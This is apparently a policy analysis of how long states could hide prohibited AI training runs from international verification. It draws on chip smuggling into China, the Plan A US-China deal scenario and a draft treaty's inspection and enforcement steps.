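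These dates give a rough idea of how long outsiders have. Suppose a state builds a secret site in 20 months, the time Horinger's first building took, and then trains a model the size of Grok 4 on 100,000 H100s for 145 days. Suppose also other governments need six months to respond, as Israel did in Syria. The last two columns use the earlier model of discovery, with an average detection time of four years or one year, counted from when outsiders could first recognize the site.

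| When outsiders could first recognize the site | Time left to get good evidence | Chance of success, 4-year average | Chance of success, 1-year average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land clearing | 19 months | 33% | 79% |
| Completed roof | 113 days | 7% | 27% |
| Start of the run | None | 0% | 0% |

Outsiders have to find the site before the chips start running. If they can't recognize it until the roof is finished, they need good evidence roughly five weeks before the chips start. Construction may also take longer than 20 months for 100,000 H100-equivalents, since Horinger took 34 months to reach 81,000. That would give outsiders more time.

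No one knows which average is realistic for data centers. Clymer's test and Epoch AI's map indicate whether analysts can find or recognize a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten assess detection at a given size, but none of them estimate how long detection takes. Epoch AI's list of 99 sites could help if analysts who didn't know the locations searched old images in chronological order and recorded when they first identified each site. The results would still make detection look faster than it would be for a hidden site, because almost none of the owners on the list were trying to hide.

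A smaller site is easier to miss but has to run for longer. Training a model like Grok 4 on 10,000 H100s would take four years, compared with 145 days at a larger site. A state that only wants to exceed the lowest proposed limit doesn't face this trade-off, because the same chips could do so in about three days.

### An undeclared run in a known data center

Evidence from construction and cooling doesn't help with a known data center, because outsiders already know what the building is. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 123,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about four months. Epoch AI has located the site and estimated its power, cost and type of chip, but says only that the chips are "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the Chinese company behind TikTok. The public therefore can't tell for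 sure who is using the chips, let alone which model they are training.

Electricity use also reveals little. AI data centers use 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity on average, according to Epoch AI, because chips sit idle or need maintenance. In the earlier example, a company put 6 percent of its chips on a prohibited run. Even if those chips had been idle before, the extra load would fit within that normal range.

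Overhead images can reveal a violation at a known site if the rule concerns something outdoors. xAI was seeking permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus in Memphis, but aerial photographs from spring 2025 showed 35. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines. A prohibited training run has no comparable outdoor sign.

Detection would therefore depend on monitoring inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten list resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and meters for power and network traffic, which could catch a prohibited run while it was under way. Inspectors could also repeat samples of the declared work to check the operator's claims, but they would discover a false declaration only after the work was done. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors check new data centers during construction for hidden rooms that could hold undeclared chips.

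Koopmanschap and Barten take it as a working assumption that a full set of such measures would be technically sufficient, but nobody has tried the complete system. Some of the measures could reduce detection time to days. Some have a long record in other industries. The United States has kept resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher cites this to argue for permanent auditors at AI companies. Scher also suggests requiring at least five employees from different divisions to sign regular statements that no prohibited research is going on, which would make it harder for a small group to keep such research secret.

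Without access to the building, other governments would have to rely on spies and whistleblowers. Even if discovery took only one year on average, a 145-day training run would have a 67 percent chance of finishing unnoticed.

### Training spread over many small sites

Developers can also divide a training run among many small groups of chips that communicate over the internet. Outsiders then can't find the site by looking for a large building with its own cooling equipment and substation. They can still look for chips missing from sales records and for the people who install and repair the chips.

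The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) examines whether a state could break the agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed by spreading training across many small sites. Their draft required registration only for clusters above a certain computing speed. The institute has now added a memory threshold of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. In its simulations, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a leading model and requires five times as many small sites. The simulations extrapolate from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried.

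The institute estimates that such a run would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. It thinks the technicians would be highly unlikely to all keep the secret, and that inspectors who found one site might be able to trace the rest. The institute is defending its own proposal, and its conclusion depends on how many people know what they are working on. With 20,000 sites and the earlier leak rate of 1 in 1,200 per person per year, 400 technicians looking after 50 sites each would keep the secret for three years on average. If each looked after 10 sites, there would be 2,000 technicians and the average would fall to about seven months.

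Each site could also be discovered on its own, by accident or inspection. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovery in a given year, outsiders would find the first of the 20,000 after six months on average. They would then have to show that it was part of a larger operation, because a few chips in one place are weak evidence of a prohibited run.

Spreading out the work also slows it down. Data has to travel over slower connections, and Epoch AI notes that links between data centers add points of failure. If the memory limit doubled the cost of computing power and the state couldn't spend more, it could buy only half as much, and a 145-day run would take 290 days. With an average detection time of one year, the chance of finishing unnoticed would fall from 67 to 45 percent.

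## Chip smuggling to China: known for years, stopped only in part

No government has publicly caught a covert training run. The closest real case is the smuggling of AI chips into China, which gives some idea of how long large, hidden movements of chips continue before anyone acts. The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Newspapers were describing the illegal trade in detail by the summer of 2024, and most of the smuggled chips seem to have arrived after that.

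### How much computing power smugglers moved

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through the end of 2025, with 90 percent confidence. The median is 660,000, about a third of China's computing power and roughly what xAI had at the time. At the top of the range, most of China's AI computing power would be smuggled. The estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

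Nobody can count the chips smuggled into China directly, so Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. The diversion estimate starts from evidence of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and reaching smugglers, often through front companies posing as the real customers. The resale estimate starts from the market for smuggled chips inside China.

For the diversion estimate, Epoch AI added up the cases in indictments and news investigations, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two unproven cases make up nearly 90 percent of that. One involves servers made by the American company Super Micro, the other a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips. Taking the midpoint for both leaves about 190,000 H100-equivalents in known cases. Epoch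 AI also assumes that about 80 percent of what the allegations describe is accurate and that about 25 percent of all smuggling has come to light:

190,000 × 0.8 ÷ 0.25 ≈ 610,000

Its simulation varies all of these assumptions together and gives a median of 530,000, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Nearly all of that spread comes from the last assumption, that 25 percent of smuggling has come to light. If only 10 percent has, the simple calculation gives 1.5 million, and if 80 percent has, 190,000. Nobody has measured this figure for chips, so Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. It covers everything that has surfaced so far, however late, so it doesn't show how quickly smuggling is detected.

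The resale estimate multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers that year, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips. Multiplying the low ends of both ranges gives under 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ends gives 1.8 million. Epoch AI then adds an allowance for buyers who import chips themselves. Its median estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

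The two estimates overlap, which is mildly reassuring, but they aren't fully independent because some of the same cases appear in both. Epoch AI's final range is also narrower than either of the ranges it combines, partly because averaging two uncertain numbers narrows the spread even when the evidence hasn't improved.

An earlier estimate came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the number smuggled in 2024 at anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips, with a median of about 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended that work to 2025. Epoch AI compares the figures, with 90 percent intervals in brackets:

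| Year | Estimate | Chips | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| 2024 | Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

Epoch AI and CNAS give similar estimates for 2024. Epoch AI's total is much higher mainly because it includes 2025, when smugglers moved more chips and more powerful ones. The agreement is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were independent, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS.

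Customs records offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the Super Micro case's ratio of price to computing power. Some of the gap could have innocent causes, but it covers only one transit country, and it makes a total in the hundreds of thousands more plausible.

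### What the chips could train

If 660,000 H100-equivalents worked together at 40 percent of their rated speed, they would finish a run the size of Grok 4's in

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (660,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.9 million seconds, or about 22 days

The low end of Epoch AI's range gives 50 days and the high end gives 9.

The evidence suggests that these chips are scattered among many owners and don't form one secret cluster. In August 2024 C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 12 state-affiliated organizations in China that had bought restricted Nvidia chips. Sellers told reporters about orders of 200 or 300 chips, and the largest single sales on Epoch AI's list are a few thousand. Quartz reported that Chinese companies planned to install more than 115,000 restricted chips in some three dozen data centers in the country's western deserts, an average of about 3,200 per site. A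 site with 3,200 H100s would need 12 years to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's.

So the 22-day figure is for a cluster that almost certainly doesn't exist. But a state wouldn't need all of the chips. About 15 percent of the median estimate would be 100,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish the same run in 145 days, and a determined government could buy or requisition that many from their owners. It would then have to move them to one site and connect them, which would take months and give outsiders a chance to notice. It could break the strictest proposed limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, without moving any chips, because one of the desert sites could do the training in nine days.

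Smuggling also weakens the estimate that a hidden cluster could contain at most about a million chips, the number untraced worldwide. Chips with a known buyer can go missing too, as Megaspeed's did.

### From first purchase to criminal charges

American prosecutors have brought five cases against 14 defendants over Nvidia equipment bound for China, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Of the cases with a detailed public timeline, the Super Micro case is by far the largest. Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers in 2024 and 2025 and that many of them went on to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went there between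 late April and mid-May 2025. At the case's average price, that is about 29,000 H100-equivalents in roughly three weeks.

Prosecutors say the sales began in "about 2024" but don't name a month, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). In August 2025 the manufacturer's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's storage sites, although prosecutors say the real ones had already left for China. The Commerce Department inspected the buyer that December. A grand jury returned an indictment on March 17, 2026, and the court unsealed it two days later.

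The inspection therefore came 11 to 24 months after the first sale, and the charges came 14 to 27 months after. According to Epoch AI, the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the buyer long before the indictment, so officials were suspicious before December. The date of the hold isn't public, but using it as the detection date would shorten the detection time and lengthen the response time.

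Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. A court filing in October showed that a contractor had pleaded guilty to four counts (AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026)). A co-founder of Super Micro has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. A former manager in Taiwan remains at large.

Singapore acted faster at first. Its police allege that two companies bought 917 servers from a third, Aperia, in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026). Prosecutors brought the investigation's first fraud charges, against three people, in February 2025, nine months after the first purchase and in the same month as the last, so the arrests may have ended the purchases. Prosecutors didn't charge the two companies until November 2026.

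The Megaspeed case took longer. The company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at its sites, according to reporting used by Epoch AI. In November 2026 American lawmakers were examining whether officials had mishandled an investigation into chip diversion (EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026)). The following month prosecutors added a defendant to the Super Micro case and alleged that the scheme had worked partly on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers (U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026)). Epoch AI had treated the two cases as separate, so its list double-counts any servers involved in both.

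| Case | First purchase | First dated official step | Charges | First purchase to charges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Super Micro | 2024 | Inspection, December 2025 | March 2026 | 14 to 27 months |
| Aperia | May 2024 | First charges, February 2025 | February 2025 (three people), November 2026 (the two buyers) | 9 months for the first charges, 30 for the buyers |
| Megaspeed | 2023 at the earliest | Not public | December 2026 (alleged customers of the scheme) | At most 4 years |

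These lags cover only schemes that were caught, but they are still long compared with a training run. If all the Super Micro servers had reached a single cluster, they could have finished a run the size of Grok 4's in about 103 days, or in about seven months if only half had arrived. Ten months passed between the large shipments of spring 2025 and the charges. The charges also didn't bring the servers back, so whoever has them can keep using them.

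### Early awareness and late enforcement

Outsiders noticed the trade while it was still small. In October 2023, CNAS guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year, and predicted larger operations. Gregory Allen writes in his *Written Testimony* to a House committee that industry sources told him large-scale smuggling of H100s was under way by early 2024. He adds that journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight separate smuggling networks in mid-2024, and that each network had evidence of completed deals worth more than $100 million.

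It therefore took about six months to detect the trade as a whole. Epoch AI's figures indicate that about three-quarters of the smuggled computing power arrived in 2025, after all of this had been published. American policy contributed to the growth. Demand for smuggled chips rose when the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for legal sale in China, in April 2025. The Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of smuggled chip sales in about three months.

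Officials could know that smuggling was happening without knowing which servers had been smuggled or where they were. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without better data on who has the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls, was also short of money. It had about $55 million a year for enforcement, while smugglers probably made $140 million from three deals, according to CNAS.

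The broadest response came 27 months after the newspaper investigations of August 2024. On November 19, 2026, a new rule began to require licenses for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. The bureau cited the risk of diversion (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). It is too early to tell how much the rule has reduced smuggling.

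### Why chip tracking under a treaty might work faster

American officials have been trying to enforce export rules inside a country that doesn't accept them. Selling smuggled chips isn't illegal in China, so once a server crosses the border, the seller has little reason to hide it and the government has no duty to report it. If China joined a treaty that required clusters to be registered, an unregistered cluster would itself be a violation, and inspectors could ask to see it without first proving how the chips got there.

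Tracking could also replace occasional investigations with routine checks. CNAS proposes that companies notify the US government whenever they export a controlled chip or transfer it to a new owner. It also wants chips to carry software that lets owners prove periodically that the chips aren't in China. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes certified distributors and tagged shipments. If owners had to prove a chip's location every month, inspectors would learn of a missing batch within weeks and know which chips were gone and who had them last. Inspectors would have noticed Megaspeed's missing 50,000 chips as they left, assuming the software worked and nobody had tampered with it.

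Some chips would miss their checks for ordinary reasons. If 1 percent of a million chips were broken or offline in a given month, inspectors would have 10,000 to account for. They could concentrate on large groups that disappeared together, since a serious training run needs thousands of chips. A state would probably be harder to catch than the smugglers have been, because most of the smugglers were merchants who had to find customers, and that is how reporters found them.

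The chips already in China would be the hardest part. A treaty would have to start with an inventory, and Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips is 1.3 million H100-equivalents wide. If China declared 500,000, nobody could tell from current estimates whether it had hidden another 100,000. Any hidden stock would shrink as chips failed, but better training methods would let the remaining ones do more.

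## A modeled secret project under a US-China agreement

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 and usually called Plan A, models a secret project using chips that China kept out of a treaty's inventory. *AI 2040* calculates that the project would need more than a decade to give China a decisive advantage, far longer than any training run takes.

Plan A, by six authors, recommends what the United States should do and tries to forecast how China and everyone else would react.

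### What the two countries agree to

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 that delays superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans in every way, until 2040. Without the deal, companies would build it in about 2030. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them to licensed data centers that both sides' auditors can inspect. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, also wrote a small part of the scenario.

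Companies keep training new models, but only up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts and spend several years working on safety. All AI research becomes public, and people everywhere can use the models.

Under these rules, a secret copy of an existing model gives little advantage, because everyone already has one. A secret project has to get well past the ceiling before the rest of the world does.

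### How many chips China could hide

The model's main figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it refers to |
| --- | --- |
| 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power | What China could divert without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, if it started a year before the deal and both governments were competent (80 percent interval) |
| 1.5 million H100-equivalents | Median size of the hidden stock, before allowing for later detection |
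| 500,000 H100-equivalents | Hidden stock in the scenario's branch about a Chinese covert project |
| 200 million H100-equivalents | World total at the start of 2029 in the scenario, with about half used for AI research and development |

The first two figures come from the scenario's supplement on covert projects. A reader quoted them under the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a follow-up post by Thomas Larsen, one of the scenario's authors. The reader didn't understand how the median could be "before accounting for detection" if the interval already assumed that the Americans had no clear evidence. The likely explanation is that outsiders have two chances to detect the project, one while China diverts the chips and another while the project runs. The 1.5 million chips have escaped detection only during the diversion.

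The interval covers 200,000 to 2.8 million of the 200 million H100-equivalents. The median is 0.75 percent of the total, while the stock in the scenario's branch is 0.25 percent, so the project in that branch is rather small by the team's estimate. Astral Codex Ten puts the untraced share at 1.5 percent, or 3 million H100-equivalents, slightly above the top of the interval.

The interval depends heavily on competent American enforcement, and smugglers have brought hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents into China despite export controls. Plan A would give inspectors much better access, but only after the deal begins, and the modeled diversion starts a year earlier.

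### From one run to a program of years

At 40 percent of their rated speed, 500,000 H100s could finish a training run the size of Grok 4's in 29 days, and 1.5 million could do it in 10. Either number of chips could exceed the loosest of the proposed limits, 10²⁷ FLOP, within two months. If China only wanted to exceed a limit, outsiders would almost certainly be too late to stop it.

By 2029, though, a model like Grok 4 would be four years old. If a leading company then used 20 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of what the scenario assigns to research and development, for a 145-day run, the project with 500,000 would need 40 times as long, or about 16 years, to do the same computation. Experiments would take more computing power than the final run, and a project trying to get ahead of everyone would have no other developer to copy.

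For a state seeking a lead, the completion time is the length of the whole research program. The length of a single training run is the right measure if one forbidden model would be valuable by itself, which depends on what models the agreement allows everyone else to have.

In the AI Futures Project's discussion of the scenario, a reader proposed destroying the chip supply chain, a step similar to one Scher and colleagues had considered. A member of the team replied that 100,000 hidden chips would give little advantage under Plan A but might matter a great deal under a long halt. During such a halt, the secret project might make its methods 10 to 100 times as efficient by 2040 and be only a few years from automating AI research, while everyone else had made no progress.

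The reader thought there was a more than 70 percent chance that spies would find such a project. Even an undetected project would have trouble using its AI to gain power, because the world would have few robots or data centers for it to take over. Under Plan A there would be a great many of both. The reader also pointed out that most AI chips probably break after about five years of use. That would hurt a covert project under Plan A too, since a program lasting more than a decade would wear out its chips at least twice and would have to hide replacements or keep a large reserve.

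### How much a lack of chips slows research

The argument for a decade or more depends mainly on how much research slows when chips are scarce. The AI Futures Project's best guess is that a tenfold cut in computing power makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. In an intelligence explosion, AI does the research that improves AI, so each advance speeds up the next.

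If every further tenfold cut has the same effect, then

slowdown = (leader's computing power ÷ hidden project's computing power)^0.78

because 10^0.78 is about 6. Compared with a company that has 20 million H100-equivalents, hidden projects of various sizes would slow down as follows:

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of world total | Slowdown | Range, using 3.5 to 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 36 times | 12 to 64 times |
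| 500,000 | 0.25% | 18 times | 7 to 28 times |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 7.5 times | 4 to 10 times |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 4.6 times | 3 to 6 times |

One reader calculated that, in the scenario, the covert project would match the best human experts in about 2043 and reach superintelligence in about 2044. In the scenario's version without a deal, companies get there in 2031, only a year after the pause takes full effect under the deal. The reader asked why the covert project should take more than ten years to do one year of work. A team member replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and that the project would have only 500,000 H100-equivalents out of 200 million.

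The rough formula supports that answer. If the remaining work would take a leading company one year, a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents would need about 18 years, not far from the scenario's 14. With 1.5 million, the team's median, it would need seven and a half years. On this calculation, "more than a decade" fits the project in the branch better than a typical project.

The formula is much simpler than the team's model and leaves out some things that would slow the project further. A hidden stock of chips shrinks as chips fail, while a company in an open race keeps adding more. Secrecy also makes it harder to recruit people and get repairs. Leaks from outside would speed the project up, though. Larsen writes that many team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain. Most of their uncertainty about the slowdown comes from not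 knowing how fast AI software is improving now.

If detection takes four years on average, even a project of seven and a half years would probably be detected before it finished. It would have a 15 percent chance of finishing unnoticed, compared with 91 percent for a 145-day run and about 1 percent for an 18-year project. A six-month delay in responding also matters much less when the project still has years to go.

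The team expects detection to improve during those years. In the scenario, governments are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they have lie detectors and tools for auditing AI systems without exposing private data. One member estimated a chance of about two in three that such lie detectors will be developed if AI development pauses at the level of top human experts. The team thinks outsiders would very likely find a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents even without lie detectors, but it is less sure in that case.

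A state could also cheat inside the declared data centers. Another reader quoted the plan's standard for checking them, which is 99.99 percent confidence that inspectors have verified 99.9 percent of the computing power. The remaining 0.1 percent of 200 million H100-equivalents is 200,000, which equals the low end of the hidden stock. That amount grows as the declared data centers do. The same reader noted that the plan concedes a cheater might disguise forbidden research as permitted work.

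### If AI already does the research

The team worries much more about covert projects if the agreement starts deep into the intelligence explosion, once AI can do all the coding in AI research or even later. In the scenario, the agreement starts about a year before that point. The team thinks the prospects are very good with that timing and would be even better with an earlier start.

A late start leaves less work to do, so a slow project can finish sooner. It also lets AIs running on the hidden chips do much of the labor, so fewer people have to know about the project.

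The table below applies the same slowdowns to different amounts of remaining work. "Work left" is the time a leading company would need to reach superintelligence at full speed. The percentages are the chances that the project finishes undetected if detection takes four years on average.

| Work left when the project starts | 500,000 H100-equivalents | 1.5 million H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
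| One year | 18 years (1%) | 7.5 years (15%) |
| Six months | 9 years (11%) | 3.8 years (39%) |
| Two months | 3 years (48%) | 15 months (73%) |

If the hidden project has 1.5 million H100-equivalents and two months of work left, it is more likely than not to finish unnoticed, almost as if it were a single long training run. Starting the count when the first chip is diverted adds a year to each of these times and gives outsiders another year to notice the project.

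The argument for a long program depends on the start date, and nobody can be sure that 2029 is early enough. According to the paper that presents the scenario, companies will probably build smarter-than-human AI within 1 to 10 years. At the short end of that range, they would have finished, or nearly finished, before the scenario's deal was signed.

### Leaked, stolen and rediscovered methods

Plan A makes all AI research public, so any secret project can read it. It allows this on the assumption that ideas will spread anyway but chips won't. The plan therefore increases computing power at the licensed sites and severely limits improvements in algorithms, the only one of the two that would also help a hidden project.

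The estimate depends heavily on whether those limits work. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, Epoch AI's central estimate, and every improvement leaked, then after about 3.4 years 500,000 chips could do what 20 million could do with the 2029 methods. The licensed companies would have the same methods and far more chips, but the ceiling would constrain them and not the secret project.

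One critic doubts that regulators could more than halve the pace of improvement. The critic imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that quietly makes its model smarter. By the time American regulators react, competitors have copied the method, and no government wants a diplomatic fight over something that looks harmless. The secret project would need 6.7 years to make up the fortyfold difference at half the usual pace, or about nine years if regulators held improvement to a factor of 1.5 a year.

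Romeo Dean and his co-authors had hoped that publishing all research would itself discourage companies from investing in it, because rivals could copy the results. Dean has since said that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation, according to a podcast exchange quoted in the AI Futures Project's discussion.

A secret project might also rediscover a forbidden method. One reader put the human brain's speed at about a thousand trillion operations a second, roughly the rated speed of one H100. With a method as efficient as the brain, the project's 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents could run more than a million artificial minds. The reply repeated that algorithms spread, unlike chips. That is a reason to restrict algorithms, but it doesn't explain what would stop a state from finding them on its own.

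The best answer in the discussion is that small projects can't find or use most algorithmic improvements. A participant estimated that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. If that is right, a project with 500,000 chips would miss much of what the licensed companies discovered, even if its researchers read every paper. But Larsen lists the effect of limiting large experiments as an open question. He says that if the limits didn't slow progress enough, governments would need another tool, such as restricting total computing power.

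Stolen weights could save the project more time than published papers could. The scenario's licensed data centers have such slow outside connections that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. The companies resume training larger models in January 2030 only because they have quickly become confident in their protections. Larsen says the exact date doesn't matter much, but the plan needs governments to agree eventually on whether theft is possible. A project could also train its own model on a stronger model's answers, and the team wants better estimates of how much it could gain from this.

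Some readers wanted to stop publication altogether. One proposed security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advanced methods. Another replied that the proposal required Chinese and American officials to watch each other's laboratories, so both governments would still learn of any very efficient method and could use it in secret. A member of the team was open to tighter restrictions with enough political support, but worried that they would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks.

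### If the deal collapses or never starts

A decade-long program is a threat only if the agreement lasts that long, and arms control agreements often don't. Astral Codex Ten cites the START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons, which lasted for decades before Russia suspended the last one in 2023, and the Iran nuclear deal, which barely lasted two years. If Plan A ended after five years, the larger danger would be an open race, with far more chips in the world than when the deal began.

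Under a proposed arrangement called mutually assured compute destruction, each side could destroy the other's declared chips if the deal fails. This would leave fewer declared chips available for AI development after a collapse, but it would also make a hidden stock more valuable. A project with 500,000 H100-equivalents is tiny in a world with 200 million, but it might be one of the largest left if most of the declared chips were destroyed.

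Larsen also suggests a version of the plan that restricts total computing power instead of algorithms, partly because governments could enforce it more easily. That version has a similar drawback. If the world had only 20 million H100-equivalents, a hidden stock of 500,000 would be 2.5 percent of the total instead of 0.25 percent.

The deal may also be impossible to negotiate. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the features most likely to attract China, access to American algorithms and time for its companies to catch up, would make the deal unacceptable in Washington. An agreement that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment, and better verification wouldn't solve either problem.

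The scenario explains China's willingness to agree by noting that it is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement, and that its leaders might fear for their own survival if the United States reached superintelligence first. It does less to explain why Washington would give up its lead, because it assumes from the start that American leaders make wise choices. Years of bargaining over that lead would also help a covert project, since China could hide more chips while AI companies came closer to automating their research.

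## What could follow the discovery of a covert training run

If a covert training run needs 145 days and another government gets good evidence of it on day 60, that government has 85 days to respond before the run finishes. It could demand an explanation, ask for an inspection, cut off trade, sabotage the computers or bomb the building. Asking questions is quick but doesn't stop the training, and the responses that could stop it risk war.

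### The steps in a draft treaty

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts an Executive Council in charge of the agreement. At first, the council's only members are the United States and China. Both have to agree before the council orders an inspection or calls for a penalty.

| Step | Deadline | Who could block it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A member country reports its concern to the suspected country and the council | Acknowledgment within 36 hours, explanation within 5 days | Nobody |
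| The council decides whether to order a challenge inspection | None | The United States or China |
| The suspected country lets inspectors in | 24 hours after the order | Nobody, though the suspected country has to approve the inspectors |
| The council finds a violation and calls for extra monitoring, surrender of chips or sanctions | None | The United States or China |
| A member takes "Protective Actions", such as sabotage, seizing chips or military strikes | None | Nobody in advance, but the council reviews the action |

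If the council decided at once, inspectors could be inside the building about six days after the first complaint. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the explanation alone. Scher and colleagues chose five days because AI changes quickly, and think even that may be too long. Six days would be fast enough in the opening example but too slow for a run just above the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which takes three days on 10,000 H100s.

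The complaint also warns the suspected country. Once the council orders an inspection, officials from other members may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The draft gives them no right to search anyone in the days before the order, when the country could copy the weights and erase its records.

The council's voting rule is a bigger weakness because the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own data center, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention gives a member no right to refuse one. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own monitoring and receive everything the treaty's inspectors learn, and by letting any member take Protective Actions without a vote. That member should normally try sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council first, except in an emergency. It must also announce what it is targeting and when it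 will stop, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade members to wait for a ruling before they act. That could work if the suspect is a third country, which has no veto. If the suspect is the United States or China, the other would probably decide alone whether to attack, and would have to trust a promise that its target won't retaliate.

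A company that breaks the limit without its government's approval is easier to deal with, because the draft treaty requires the government to halt the run and report it. A country could also leave the treaty openly. It would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and surrender or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. If it refused to give up the chips, other governments would know about the danger from the start.

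### Who controls the switch

Whoever controls the chips can stop them almost immediately. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, though it was describing its own computers, which it can stop on its own authority. Koopmanschap and Barten consider complete shutdown a reliable last resort at monitored sites because the operator can cut power to every chip from a single point. In a dispute between states, the operator works for the violator or takes orders from it, so other governments need its cooperation or some means of force.

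An agreement could transfer some of that control in advance. The draft treaty mentions chips that the Executive Council could disable remotely. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that resist tampering by a state. They are optimistic that installing them in existing chips would take another one to two years, if inspectors were already tracking the chips. But the council would have to agree to use the mechanisms, so a suspected member could veto the shutdown of its own chips.

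A simpler precaution would be for inspectors to insist on slow connections between chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does, so a state would have to rewire its data center before a prohibited run. This would lengthen its preparation and give inspectors a chance to notice.

### Sanctions and chip cutoffs

The UN imposed new sanctions nine months after the discovery of one undeclared Iranian enrichment plant and four and a half years after the discovery of another. A single government can ban exports faster, but a ban doesn't affect chips the violator has already installed. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that powerful states could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years. In the opening example, a cutoff on day 60 would mainly prevent the violator from replacing chips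 that failed during the remaining 85 days. Most chips last for years, so the run would probably finish.

The threat of a cutoff might still deter a state from starting. A cutoff could also limit the state's use of the finished model, since the state would continue to need working chips to run it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

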